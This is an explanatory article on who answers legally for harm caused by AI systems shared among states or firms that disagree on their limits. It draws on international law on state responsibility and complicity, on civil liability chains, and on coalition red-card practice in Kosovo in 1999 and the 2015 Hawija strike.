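# Who Answers for a Shared AI System When Partners Disagree on Its Limits

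## Shared AI systems, their limits and the ways of answering for harm

A shared AI system is an artificial intelligence system that more than one state or firm, each called a partner, helps to build, supply or run. Some shared systems are decision-support systems, which find, rank or propose options, such as targets for an air strike, for a person to approve. Others are general language models built into office programs, phones and toys. Partners seldom want exactly the same thing from the system, and one may forbid a use that another considers lawful and useful. A limit is the rule, contract term or technical block that forbids the use. When the system then contributes to someone's death or loss, it matters who could have refused the use and who has to answer for the harm.

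Sharing takes three main forms. In a coalition, several states use one system. In March 2025, for example, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, military software from the American company Palantir, for its operational command, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). In joint development, two partners build one model. Microsoft, for instance, provided money and computing power, and OpenAI trained models that both companies later sold. In a resale chain, firms resell access to a model they did not make. For example, a developer sells access to a cloud company, which sells it to a toy maker, which uses the model in a talking bear that answers children's questions.

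How a system is shared affects what each partner can see. In a coalition headquarters, officers from several countries may look at the same target file. A developer at the top of a resale chain may know little more about a customer than that it sends text and pays its bills.

### Why partners disagree, and where they can refuse

Partners can disagree in good faith. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, gave four reasons why close allies reach different legal positions. They may have joined different treaties. They may read the same rule differently: the United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic targets, as military objectives, while many of its allies regard them as civilian. They may agree on the rule but differ over whether a particular building meets it. And they may differ in how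 willing they are to risk being found wrong, partly because the consequences differ. A party to the European Convention on Human Rights risks a binding judgment, whereas the United Nations Human Rights Committee can only issue findings without formal legal force. Companies can differ over risk too, as when a toy maker and a model developer read a child-safety rule the same way but disagree about how much risk to take.

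A partner can refuse at three points, the first of which is in advance. A state does this with a caveat, which restricts what its forces may do in a coalition. A supplier does it with a usage policy, its contractual list of forbidden uses. Such a limit covers every future use with little effort, but its author writes it before knowing the facts of any of them, and somebody else often has to apply it.

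A partner can also refuse individual uses. In NATO operations, a national officer called the red-card holder can veto a mission that involves their own state's forces, bases or equipment. Goddard noted that this officer needs legal advice and all the imagery and intelligence necessary for an informed decision.

The remaining option is for a state to withdraw its forces or for a supplier to end access. Leaving prevents further uses but does not repair harm already done. Governments may fear that leaving will look like an admission of responsibility. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, thought that it should not, because a state that ends its help when the facts have changed does not accept responsibility for its earlier help by doing so.

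Shared air bases offer a comparison with shared AI systems, because a host country can refuse to let an ally use them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested that power. Under a long-standing agreement, the United States must ask before it uses British bases. Britain at first refused, and British media attributed the decision to legal advice about complicity, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*. On 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted a narrower request, for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles at source, according to the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026). In April a defence minister told parliament that Britain considered such permissions case by case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026). Spain refused outright to let its bases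 be used, even for refuelling, and at least eleven American aircraft left, according to Truthout's *Spain Denies Use of Bases for US Forces*.

Britain allowed American aircraft to fly from its bases to strike missile facilities that Iran had used against countries not previously involved in the conflict, but not to protect American forces or Israel. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could sort the missile sites in this way, since some had presumably fired at all of these targets. Just Security noted that the same command structures, logistics and intelligence served both the defensive strikes and the wider campaign, and that Britain might not know enough about American flights to tell the two apart. A partner in a shared software system can easily have the same problem if it has a clear right to refuse certain uses but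 too little information to exercise that right.

### Four senses of "answer for"

Answering for harm can mean at least four things. A state that breaks an obligation under international law bears state responsibility, and must stop the breach and make reparation. Criminal responsibility falls on individuals, whom a court can punish. Under civil liability, a person who has suffered a loss can sue a firm, another person or sometimes a government for money. Partners can also owe each other payment under their contract, though the victim is usually not a party to it.

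Suppose an army breaks the law of war by failing to keep its records current. A company's decision-support system, which the army uses, relies on an outdated record that marks a clinic as a barracks, and an officer with no reason for suspicion approves a strike that kills patients. The state is responsible because the army is part of it. The officer has probably committed no crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and neither is true of this officer. The rules of state responsibility do not apply to the company because it is not a state. A civil court might still order it to compensate the patients' families if the software was defective and no immunity for military suppliers applied. If the army had promised in the contract to cover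 such losses, the company could then recover the money from the army.

### When an act belongs to a state

The usual starting point for state responsibility is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of independent legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty, though courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its own obligations. Attribution means treating conduct as the act of a particular state. Because each partner has its own obligations, a joint strike can be lawful for one partner and unlawful for another.

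Under Article 7 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), what soldiers do as organs of their state is the state's conduct, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. So if a soldier ignores a national caveat while following a foreign commander's order, the state that wrote the caveat may still be responsible. A company's conduct counts as a state's in narrower circumstances, chiefly where the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority (Article 5) or where the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). Selling software to a defence ministry would not normally be enough.

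Courts have mostly not let a state escape responsibility by placing its forces under someone else's command. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch troops serving in Iraq under a British headquarters to the Netherlands, because the Dutch government had kept full command and its own rules on the use of force. The Dutch Supreme Court had gone further in 2013, in cases about Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion of United Nations peacekeepers near Srebrenica in 1995. It attributed the battalion's wrongful eviction of people from its compound to the Netherlands, partly because the government could have prevented the evictions if it had learned of them in time.

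Goddard inferred that if the ability to prevent an act amounts to control over it, a state that keeps a veto can hardly ever give up control. On that view, the red card protects a state from joining an unlawful strike, but if the state lets the strike go ahead, the red card helps to show that the strike was its own. One country's courts reached this broad view of control in a dispute over forces lent to an international organisation, and other courts may not follow it. In 2007 the European Court attributed detentions by NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the United Nations alone. Goddard still advised states to assume that they remain responsible for their own forces in all but the clearest cases.

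### Aid or assistance: Article 16

Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. Aid can consist of bases, weapons, money or intelligence. It can presumably also include software and data, since allies already give each other access to electronic systems that hold enormous amounts of information, as Milanovic (2021) pointed out in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*.

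The help must make a real difference, but it need not be indispensable. In Moynihan's examples, a state that lets foreign aircraft refuel on the way to an unlawful attack contributes significantly to it. A state that gives a foreign police force ten jeeps for traffic duty, and so frees other jeeps for an assault on a rebel group, probably does not contribute significantly to the assault. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (May 2026) similarly distinguished passively hosting American bases from actively consenting to strike planning. The same reasoning seems to separate a partner that houses a server from one that helps the system choose targets.

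Lawyers disagree most about the helper's state of mind. The text of Article 16 refers to "knowledge", but the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. Under the text alone, a government is responsible if it knows its ally is bombing unlawfully and keeps sending intelligence because it values the alliance. Under a strict reading of the commentary, it might not be responsible, since it never wanted the bombing. Supporters of the intent requirement fear that a test based on knowledge alone would discourage ordinary cooperation between allies. Critics answer that helpers are far more often indifferent to illegality than eager for it, so the rule would apply to almost nobody if it required real purpose.

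Moynihan's solution closes most of the gap. She accepted that intent is necessary but defined it as the Rome Statute does. A state has the required intent if it knows or is virtually certain that its partner will use the help unlawfully, even if it does not want that to happen. She would also count wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge despite credible evidence. Carelessness is not enough. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed covering states that "should have known", but the Commission did not adopt this.

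A partner that does not ask may therefore avoid responsibility. Goddard thought that a state that chooses not to enquire arguably bears no responsibility under Article 16. Moynihan agreed that the article contains no duty to enquire, but warned that a court may treat silence despite credible reports as turning a blind eye. Courts can also infer knowledge from circumstances. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known of the minelaying. Specific rules may be stricter than the general one. In Milanovic's example of intelligence that contributes to torture, a state can be complicit if it was aware of the risk and shared the intelligence anyway.

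A state held responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act may still owe less than the state it helped. It answers for its assistance to the extent that the assistance caused or contributed to the act. If the act would clearly have happened anyway, the assisting state owes no compensation for the act itself. A state that supplied one of dozens of data feeds would have an obvious argument that the act would have happened without its data.

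### Several states responsible for one act: Article 47

Sometimes a state does more than help, and the same wrongful act is attributable to several states. Article 47 then allows the injured state to hold each of them responsible. The injured state cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others.

The leading example is Nauru's case against Australia over its phosphate lands. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered the Pacific island, with Australia running it from day to day, but Nauru sued only Australia. The International Court of Justice rejected Australia's objection that the claim had to include all three states. It left open whether Australia would have to compensate Nauru for all of the damage or only a share. The parties settled before the court decided, so no ruling required Australia to pay. Australia agreed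 to pay an amount equal to Nauru's full claim in instalments, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

The International Law Commission deliberately did not make that outcome a general rule. Article 47 neither establishes nor excludes liability for the whole loss in every case of shared conduct. Separate wrongs can also produce one loss. In the Corfu Channel, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines and Albania had failed to warn the ships, and nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's part reduced Albania's responsibility.

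### Civil liability, and who pays in the end

Firms mostly meet these problems in national courts, which use different terms. Under fault liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. This is hard when the relevant records are spread across three companies' computers. Under product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove a lack of care. The maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, but the claimant must still prove the defect and its link to the harm. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product.

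Suppose a talking toy gives a child dangerous advice and the family's loss is $1 million. A court assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the toy maker, 30 per cent to the reseller of the model and 20 per cent to its developer. Under joint and several liability, the family can recover the whole $1 million from any one of them, and will probably choose the developer, which has the most money. The developer can then claim $500,000 from the toy maker and $300,000 from the reseller. If the toy maker is bankrupt, the developer bears the toy maker's share or, in some countries, splits it with the reseller. Where the law instead makes each company liable only for its own share, the family bears the toy maker's share and recovers only $500,000.

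The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects takes the same approach. If two states' space objects collide and damage a third state, that state can claim full compensation from either of the other two. Those two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the degree of fault.

A contract can change which partner finally bears the loss. An indemnity is one partner's promise to cover another's losses. If the reseller in the toy case had promised to indemnify the developer against misuse by the reseller's customers, the developer could recover the whole million from it, even though the court had put the reseller's share of the blame at 30 per cent. The family never signed that contract, so it can still sue the developer first. If the reseller then has neither the money nor the insurance to keep its promise, the developer bears the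 loss.

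## National caveats and red cards in coalition air campaigns

Air forces had to manage disagreements between allies long before they shared targeting software. A coalition headquarters pools aircraft, airfields, tankers and intelligence from several states. NATO governments agree on a campaign together, and each can then use caveats and red cards to keep its own forces out of particular strikes.

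### From nomination to strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, but governments have a say before the first of them. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member government sits, approves the rules of engagement, the level of civilian harm that commanders may accept, and the target sets. A target set is a broad category, such as air defences. Each state also declares its caveats, ideally during planning, including which targets need its own approval and who can give it. The headquarters then works through these steps:

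1. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, sets objectives and picks the approved target sets that serve them.
2. Analysts identify a possible target, say a fuel depot, and work out exactly where it is and what the enemy uses it for. Intelligence staff at a higher headquarters check the work. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff then decides whether the depot is a valid target. Some objects end up on a restricted list or a no-strike list instead.
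3. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
4. The commander ranks the targets and approves or cancels each one. The approved list is a formal order to attack.
5. The air headquarters issues an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets, and crews plan and fly the missions.
6. Staff assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to attack again.

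NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes air planners' own cycle, in which they match weapons and aircraft to targets in one phase and write the tasking order in the next. A state that refuses before the match creates little extra work for the planners, but if it refuses after the order has gone out, someone has to rebuild a mission.

Two groups of lawyers advise on targets. The headquarters' legal advisers work for the commander from the moment analysts first look at a target, and can ask for more intelligence if the file has too little. National lawyers advise their own state's red-card holder, a term taken from football, where a player who receives a red card has to leave the pitch. NATO dropped the term from its targeting doctrine in 2021 but kept the power, which now belongs to a "national approval authority".

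A government usually limits how much expected civilian harm its red-card holder can approve. If the estimate for a strike is within that limit, the officer can decide on the spot. Otherwise, the decision goes to the capital. According to Goddard, the coalition commander and the red-card holders usually consider a target at the same time, so national approval need not add a separate stage. Approval can still be slow. NATO asks states to say well in advance which targets they regard as sensitive, so that planners can allow for the national reviews. Advance notice is harder to give for targets that turn up unexpectedly and that commanders want to hit within the current day's operations.

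The red-card holder may also depend on figures from other countries. NATO uses the American method for estimating civilian harm, and the states that use a weapon typically hold its technical data. An officer whose country supplies only a tanker may therefore have to trust an estimate they cannot reproduce. The Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq showed that a veto offers little protection when the information behind the decision is wrong.

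Suppose a fuel depot stands beside a block of flats, and the planners have assigned one country's jets to bomb it and another country's tanker to refuel them. If the red-card holder for the jets refuses, those jets do not take part in the strike. The depot remains on the target list, and the planners can offer it to a third ally, choose a smaller weapon, or wait until the residents have left. If the tanker's owner also refuses, the planners need another tanker. A state that withholds its jets but supplies fuel or intelligence remains part of the operation, and the rules on aid or assistance can still apply to it.

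A government has a much stronger power in the North Atlantic Council. Because the Council works by consensus, one member can keep a whole group of targets off limits to everyone. People often call both powers a veto, which has confused the debate about Kosovo since 1999.

### Kosovo, 1999

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO, which then had nineteen members, bombed Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the killing and expulsion of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. In *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, Lambeth (2001) traced how targets moved through the system. He wrote the study for the US Air Force and shares much of its commanders' frustration.

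Analysts in England collected the intelligence. Planners in Belgium and Germany built a file on each target, and lawyers checked it against the law of war. The file then went through a coordination board to Admiral James Ellis in Naples and on to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, who reviewed every target himself. Approved files went back down the chain so that staff could choose aim points and weapons. Even then, American or NATO political authorities could withdraw a target. The United States proposed most of the targets that NATO hit because it had most of the intelligence.

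All nineteen NATO governments had to agree before the campaign moved from one phase to the next. From 30 March 1999, according to Lambeth, only Britain, France and the United States reviewed individual targets. All three insisted on seeing any target with high political significance or a serious risk to civilians, and France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro, then part of Yugoslavia. On targets, the other sixteen voted only on new categories. One American general complained that nineteen architects were redrawing the blueprint every day, which was an exaggeration, at least after the first week.

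Some allies would not approve a target at all, some would not let aircraft attack it from their soil, and others would not bomb it themselves but did not object if another ally did. NATO officials reported that up to half of the strike missions proposed in the first week did not go ahead because of the weather and "other considerations", which often meant an ally's refusal. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown, so it is unclear how many missions were stopped by refusals.

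Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who commanded the air campaign, blamed France in particular. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee after the war that France had played "the red card" to remove groups of targets from the list, including some in Belgrade and Montenegro, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1999). He said Serbian forces had a refuge there and kept threatening NATO's aircrews. He would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night if the decision had been his alone.

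Short described something that went further than a red card as NATO doctrine defines it. A French red card would have kept French aircraft away from Montenegro but left the Americans free to bomb it. Short complained that the targets came off the list for everyone.

Others besides France also restrained the campaign. Clark and Short disagreed throughout about what to bomb. Clark wanted to hit Serbian troops in Kosovo, while Short thought chasing hidden troops wasted sorties. In video conferences, Clark would ask whether a building was an apartment block, or call off attacks already in progress. Planners had to stop using cluster bombs after a critical CNN report, on orders from what one officer called the "highest levels". Ellis later complained that the White House's and the Council's approval processes had helped the enemy.

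### American missions outside NATO's tasking

During the campaign, US European Command, rather than NATO, assigned missions to B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and to cruise missiles, using its own targeting team and tasking order. Lambeth reported that the Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these sorties from its allies, partly to keep control of the aircraft and partly for fear of leaks. Other governments could review only those targets that were politically significant or close to civilians.

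The fear of leaks had some basis. In the campaign's third week, cruise missiles hit two empty Interior Ministry buildings in Belgrade that had been full of employees a day earlier. Clark said after the war that at least one ally had passed secret targeting information to Yugoslavia. A partner needs details of a strike to decide whether to refuse it, but each additional person who sees them increases the risk that the enemy will learn of the strike.

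Secrecy also caused problems. American aircraft sometimes appeared without warning on the screens of NATO's radar planes, and Short recalled that he constantly had to tell allied leaders to "trust me". The secrecy probably did little to weaken the allies' red cards, which covered only their own forces. But an ally that did not know about a mission could not judge whether its airfields or airspace were supporting that mission.

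### Cohen's reply

William Cohen, the US defense secretary, explained the same constraints differently to the Senate committee. He argued that NATO would never have launched the campaign if some members had demanded anything other than gradual escalation, and that Milosevic would then have got away with ethnic cleansing. This argument was about the pace of the bombing and does not show that France needed to protect any particular target in Montenegro. Cohen also said that the United States could not have fought alone, because it relied on allied airfields, overflight rights and logistics.

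Cohen was defending his own department's record, and there is no way to test his argument. But the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo*, written for a senator in November 1999, supports the core of it. The report attributes the gradual approach largely to the wish to keep the allies united, and says that Italy and Greece might have struggled to contain public opposition to heavier bombing. It also says that restraint gave Milosevic time and the initiative. The gradual approach had other causes too. Many Western policymakers expected a few modest strikes to work, as they believed bombing had in Bosnia in 1995, and starting slowly let NATO test Serbian air defences at less risk to its crews.

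People harmed by the war had trouble holding a state responsible. *Behrami v. France* was decided in the same 2007 judgment as the case on the Kosovo detentions. The claimants alleged that French peacekeepers had failed to mark or defuse leftover cluster munitions, Goddard noted. The European Court of Human Rights held that the United Nations mission in Kosovo was responsible for clearing them, so it never had to examine what France had done.

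### Afghanistan and Iraq

NATO's ground war in Afghanistan made caveats notorious, though some of the allies' deepest differences there were about the law itself. According to Goddard, who drew on work by the Dutch lawyer Marten Zwanenburg, several of the states involved disagreed about whether the fighting amounted to an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, troops may generally attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but outside one they usually may not. The allies' disagreement over military objectives also arose in Afghanistan. Two contingents could therefore work from the same coalition plan and still respond differently to a request for an air strike.

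Counts of caveats are a poor measure of this. NATO states report their caveats formally, so commanders should know about them, but the list may be incomplete, as Goddard noted, citing a 2009 study of the Afghan caveats by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman. Commanders discover some restrictions only when a contingent declines a request. A total would also give the same weight to a rule that keeps troops out of half the country and a rule that requires their commander to consult the home government first.

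Coalitions often draw up a matrix of each state's position on questions likely to arise, as the coalition in Iraq did. This helps planners avoid assigning a mission to a state that will refuse it. It helps less when two states have agreed to the same words but would apply them differently. For example, they may differ on how sure they must be that a man belongs to an armed group before they attack him.

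Individuals sometimes refuse to take part too. In 2003 a German army major declined to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in his favour in June 2005, on the grounds of freedom of conscience. The judgment is among the German cases in *Closer to home* (2021), a comparison of how five states' laws and policies affect their operations with partners. The major had much less power than a red-card holder, because he could only keep himself out of the project and had no say in how anyone used the software.

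### The legal case for caveats

Legal interoperability is the ability of forces with different legal positions to operate together. Treaties account for some of the differences. When Goddard wrote in 2017, 21 of the other 27 NATO members had joined all four of the main agreements on warfare and weapons that the United States had not. But he thought differences in interpretation probably caused more trouble, since much of the law binds every state whether or not it has signed the treaty.

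The United States recorded ten reservations to the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, several of them about the law. Under the doctrine, commanders should presume that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States replied that customary law contains no such presumption and that requiring one might demand more certainty than combat allows. If a warehouse normally stores food and one uncertain report places weapons inside, an officer who follows the doctrine would leave it alone unless better evidence arrived. An American officer might reach the same decision, but would not start from a legal presumption that the warehouse is civilian.

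The two sides also disagreed about whether a hospital that houses an enemy command post keeps its protected status. Under the doctrine, it does if it still treats patients. The United States objected that an enemy could then shield any headquarters by putting it in a working hospital. It argued that military use removes the protected status, although attackers would still have to weigh the expected harm to patients. Germany separately objected that the doctrine's definition of a dual-use object was legally incorrect.

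Allies can disagree even about whether a war is legal. Britain accepts that a state may use force, in very limited circumstances, to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Goddard noted that the United States finds no such exception in the United Nations Charter's rule on the use of force. Yet both countries bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, partly for humanitarian reasons.

A coalition can handle these differences in two ways. It can adopt the strictest member's position on every rule, which makes the rules simple and should mean that every member considers every strike lawful. But a state then has to give up strikes it considers lawful, even where no other member would be responsible for them. Members may also still not trust one another to apply the shared rules, particularly when many lives are at stake. Alternatively, each state can follow its own rules and police its own forces,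 which preserves flexibility but makes it harder for commanders to predict what each contingent will do.

Most coalitions combine common rules with national caveats and red cards. Goddard observed that common rules become more valuable as forces integrate, because states find it harder to control everything for which they may be responsible. Shared targeting software such as Maven makes this even harder, since several states' data and analysts may contribute to a single target.

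### Do caveats shift risk to other allies?

The main criticism of caveats is that they let a state benefit from a campaign while other countries' crews do the dangerous or legally doubtful work. Kosovo partly supports this. When an ally declined to bomb a target but was happy for others to do so, another country's pilots had to fly the mission, and their government took on the main responsibility for the strike.

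It is hard to say how much risk allied refusals shifted to the United States. The United States bore the brunt of the air campaign, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but its allies were short of precision weapons and aircraft able to fight at night, so the Americans would have flown most of the difficult missions even if no ally had refused anything. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Cohen told the Senate that the allies had committed about the same proportion of their air forces as the United States had.

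Short's charge was different because it concerned targets that were taken off the list for all the allies. Any NATO crew within range of the spared forces faced the danger, whatever its government thought about the target. NATO lost two aircraft to enemy fire in 78 days and had no combat deaths, which suggests the added danger was modest, though NATO's good fortune in one campaign is weak evidence about future ones.

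A clearer transfer of risk, from aircrews to people on the ground, came from a rule meant to protect the pilots rather than from any national caveat. For most of the campaign, NATO crews bombed from above 15,000 feet to stay out of reach of Serbian guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Lambeth found that crews had more trouble telling military vehicles from civilian ones at that height, and that this contributed to at least one of the dozen or so well-known incidents in which NATO killed civilians.

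Critics also blame national approvals for delay. One official complained that radar aircraft could not direct jets to the moving targets they found, because approval took too long. But the radar could not tell a column of refugees from one of troops, so faster approval might well have led to more refugee deaths.

Caveats are easiest to defend when a refusal affects only the refusing state's own forces. The coalition loses that state's aircraft for one target but keeps them for the rest of the war, and it can still strike the target if another ally is willing. If NATO had required every member to fly every approved mission, it would probably have had fewer members in the campaign or a shorter list of approved targets. Caveats are harder to defend when one government can block a target for everyone, because an ally that disagrees can then strike it only by acting outside the coalition. In such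 cases the objecting government should have to give reasons, especially if the target threatens other countries' crews.

Timing also caused much of the trouble in Kosovo. NATO had expected the bombing to last a few days and had no smooth procedure for developing and reviewing targets until late April, a month into the campaign. Until then, planners assigned missions before the political authorities had approved them, and took them off the list at the last minute when approval did not come.

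## The Hawija air strike and the limits of a Dutch veto

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the northern Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. As far as anyone knows, AI played no part in the strike. The case is still a useful comparison for shared AI systems because Dutch officers had the right to refuse the mission, while the United States held nearly all the information about the target.

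The Netherlands Ministry of Defence launched an independent inquiry into the strike in 2020 at parliament's request, led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager. Most of what is public about the strike comes from the inquiry's report (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). The commission, usually called the Sorgdrager commission, interviewed the Dutch officers and pilots, American officials, Iraqi ministers and people in Hawija.

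### What the Dutch officers had to work with

The coalition against Islamic State ran its air campaign from a headquarters in Qatar. The United States led the coalition and supplied most of the intelligence, but it shared some of this only with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and not with the Netherlands.

The commander of the F-16 detachment in Jordan formally held the Dutch red card. He delegated the work to two pilots at the headquarters in Qatar, who had arrived in May 2015. Before then one officer had done the job alone, about sixteen hours a day with no days off. The two pilots could approve only strikes that the coalition expected to kill no civilians. If it expected any civilian deaths, they had to refuse or consult the commander.

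Dutch officers refused some targets before an attack began, but the Sorgdrager commission found no sign that they had ever stopped an attack already under way. After consulting The Hague, they declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because the estimate included possible civilian deaths. In May 2015 they also declined a target after video showed civilians close to it. In both cases, they had been given information about the danger to civilians before they decided.

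The two pilots were less well equipped to find a danger that the Americans had missed or left out. Neither had a lawyer or an intelligence specialist beside him. The detachment's legal adviser was in Jordan, because Five Eyes restrictions had kept foreign lawyers out of the targeting process in Qatar. The coalition partly lifted those restrictions in February 2015, but the Dutch did not decide to move the adviser until May, and he started work in Qatar in late June, after the strike. A Dutch military intelligence expert did not join the headquarters until mid-2016.

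Like the Netherlands, Denmark is not in the Five Eyes, but it sent a red-card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish official told the commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was usually because their intelligence officer thought the information was too poor. So the Dutch were short of expertise partly because of whom they chose to send.

### The American intelligence and damage estimate

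American analysts located the factory, a group of warehouses, in December 2014 and watched it until May 2015. Between December and April they had thirteen sets of images and saw activity inside the compound only three times. Every American intelligence agency accepted it as a target. The CIA confirmed it from four human sources, but noted that civilians might be harmed because there was a residential neighbourhood next door.

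The first plan called for five 500-pound bombs. The estimate for that plan included civilian deaths, and the coalition's limit at the time was zero. Planners therefore changed the weapons to one 500-pound bomb and five Small Diameter Bombs, which weigh about 250 pounds each and scatter fewer fragments. They now expected a daytime strike to kill one civilian, the factory's guard, and a night strike to kill none. They also expected damage to neighbouring business premises, some only twelve metres away.

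The estimation method covered only the coalition's own bombs, not secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off something already at the target. American doctrine left the commander to keep that risk in mind. The target file recorded six detections of homemade explosives at the site in April and May but gave no quantities. An estimate of zero deaths therefore meant that the bombs themselves should kill no civilians at night, assuming the bomb factory's contents would add little to the blast.

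In May 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the risk of secondary explosions. The Sorgdrager commission found no trace of such an assessment. The two red-card holders thought the minister might have meant them, but said they had not made one. American officials said they brought in such experts only for sensitive targets such as chemical plants. They called Hawija an outlier because earlier strikes on many bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan had caused nothing comparable.

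Coalition staff discussed the target on 28 and 29 May in two meetings that the Dutch could attend. The papers for the second meeting listed the warehouses to the east and west as the only concern about nearby damage and did not mention homes. Three hours after that meeting, an American board in Kuwait considered the target. The Dutch officers whom the commission interviewed did not know what this board was. Lieutenant General James Terry, the American commander of the operation, approved the strike at the board's meeting and asked for it to be carried out as soon as possible. The board expected the strike to "moderately degrade" Islamic State's ability to make car bombs for its offensive in the Tigris valley.

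Iraq also had a say. Jumaa Inad, who later became Iraq's defence minister, told the commission that he had approved the strike as the sector commander and that headquarters in Baghdad had then given final approval. He believed the factory had to be destroyed even if people died.

### The Dutch decision

Only the Netherlands and the United States in the coalition had Small Diameter Bombs, and the Americans were busy using theirs in Syria. On 31 May, two days before the planned date of the strike, the headquarters formally asked the Dutch to carry it out. By then, American analysts had been working on the target for about six months.

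One of the red-card holders had seen a first version of the plan the day before, which set the attack for 9 p.m. He objected that people in Hawija go outside at that hour to cool down. His colleague remembered a mosque and worried that worshippers would walk home through the industrial area. The two men told the American planner that the Netherlands would not fly the mission at nine. The planner resisted at first because he would have to rearrange the tanker aircraft, but then moved the attack to 11:58 p.m.

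This was a sensible use of the veto, and it may well have saved lives. But the officers were correcting a detail they could judge from general knowledge of Iraqi summers, and they could not check the rest of the file in the same way. One of them told the commission that there had been no residential area within a few hundred metres of the target. He did not remember anyone mentioning the CIA, and said that the Americans never told the Dutch where any particular piece of information came from. The detachment commander in Jordan left the judgement to his officers in Qatar and relied on the Americans. He said that the Netherlands would carry out an attack if the Americans considered the target good enough.

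The pilots knew even less. Their target package listed the detections of explosives but did not show the surrounding neighbourhoods. They released their weapons from eight to sixteen kilometres away, too far to see details on the ground. The heaviest bomb failed to explode. The first of the smaller ones hit the warehouses and set off a blast so large that the pilots could not see the others land. People in the headquarters in Qatar fell silent when a drone sent pictures of the crater.

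### Deaths, damage and missing evidence

The next morning news agencies and Al Jazeera reported that the strike had killed at least 70 people, including civilians. Media estimates soon ranged from 70 to 150 dead, counting both civilians and fighters. The American military recorded 70 civilian deaths as "more likely than not" and included them in its published total from April 2017. In November 2019 the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that there were about 70 victims, including Islamic State fighters. The Sorgdrager commission called this careless, because the American figure covered only civilians.

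The commission concluded that the strike killed at least 70 civilians, while PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counts at least 85 deaths. Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. An exact total is probably impossible to establish, because displaced families were living in the industrial area and Islamic State controlled the town until 2017.

Estimates of the damage differed because the first Dutch assessment relied on a satellite photograph that showed hardly any of the neighbourhoods around the industrial area. On it, the detachment commander marked with red crosses the few dozen buildings in the industrial area that he believed the blast had destroyed or damaged. He did not see the American drone video until two weeks later, because the Dutch had no secure connection for sending video from Qatar to Jordan.

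The Dutch also had their own video of the town, filmed by another pair of F-16s on the morning after the strike. In 2022 the defence ministry told the commission that it had judged this video irrelevant and recorded over it. The commission published its report in January 2025 without having seen the video. In March 2025 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* quoted a senior defence official who did not believe the video was gone, and three days later the minister announced that it had been found at Leeuwarden air base.

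In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) reported that the video shows the blast had destroyed or damaged parts of the adjoining neighbourhoods as well as buildings in the industrial area. The commission had asked for the video repeatedly since 2021. The ministry's own archive had held a searchable copy since November 2024, while the inquiry was still running. The addendum concluded that the commission had never had all the relevant material and that the ministry's records on the strike had serious gaps. The United States can't be blamed for these failures.

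Parliament and the public also waited years for basic facts. Within hours of the strike, the detachment commander told his superiors in The Hague that civilians had probably died. On 15 June 2015 the ministry received an American report that found this credible. Eight days later the government told parliament that it knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths in Iraq. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked in August 2015 whether the Netherlands had been involved, and the ministry could not later establish whether it had replied. The Dutch role became public only in October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* reported it. Until then, survivors could not know which coalition member to hold to account.

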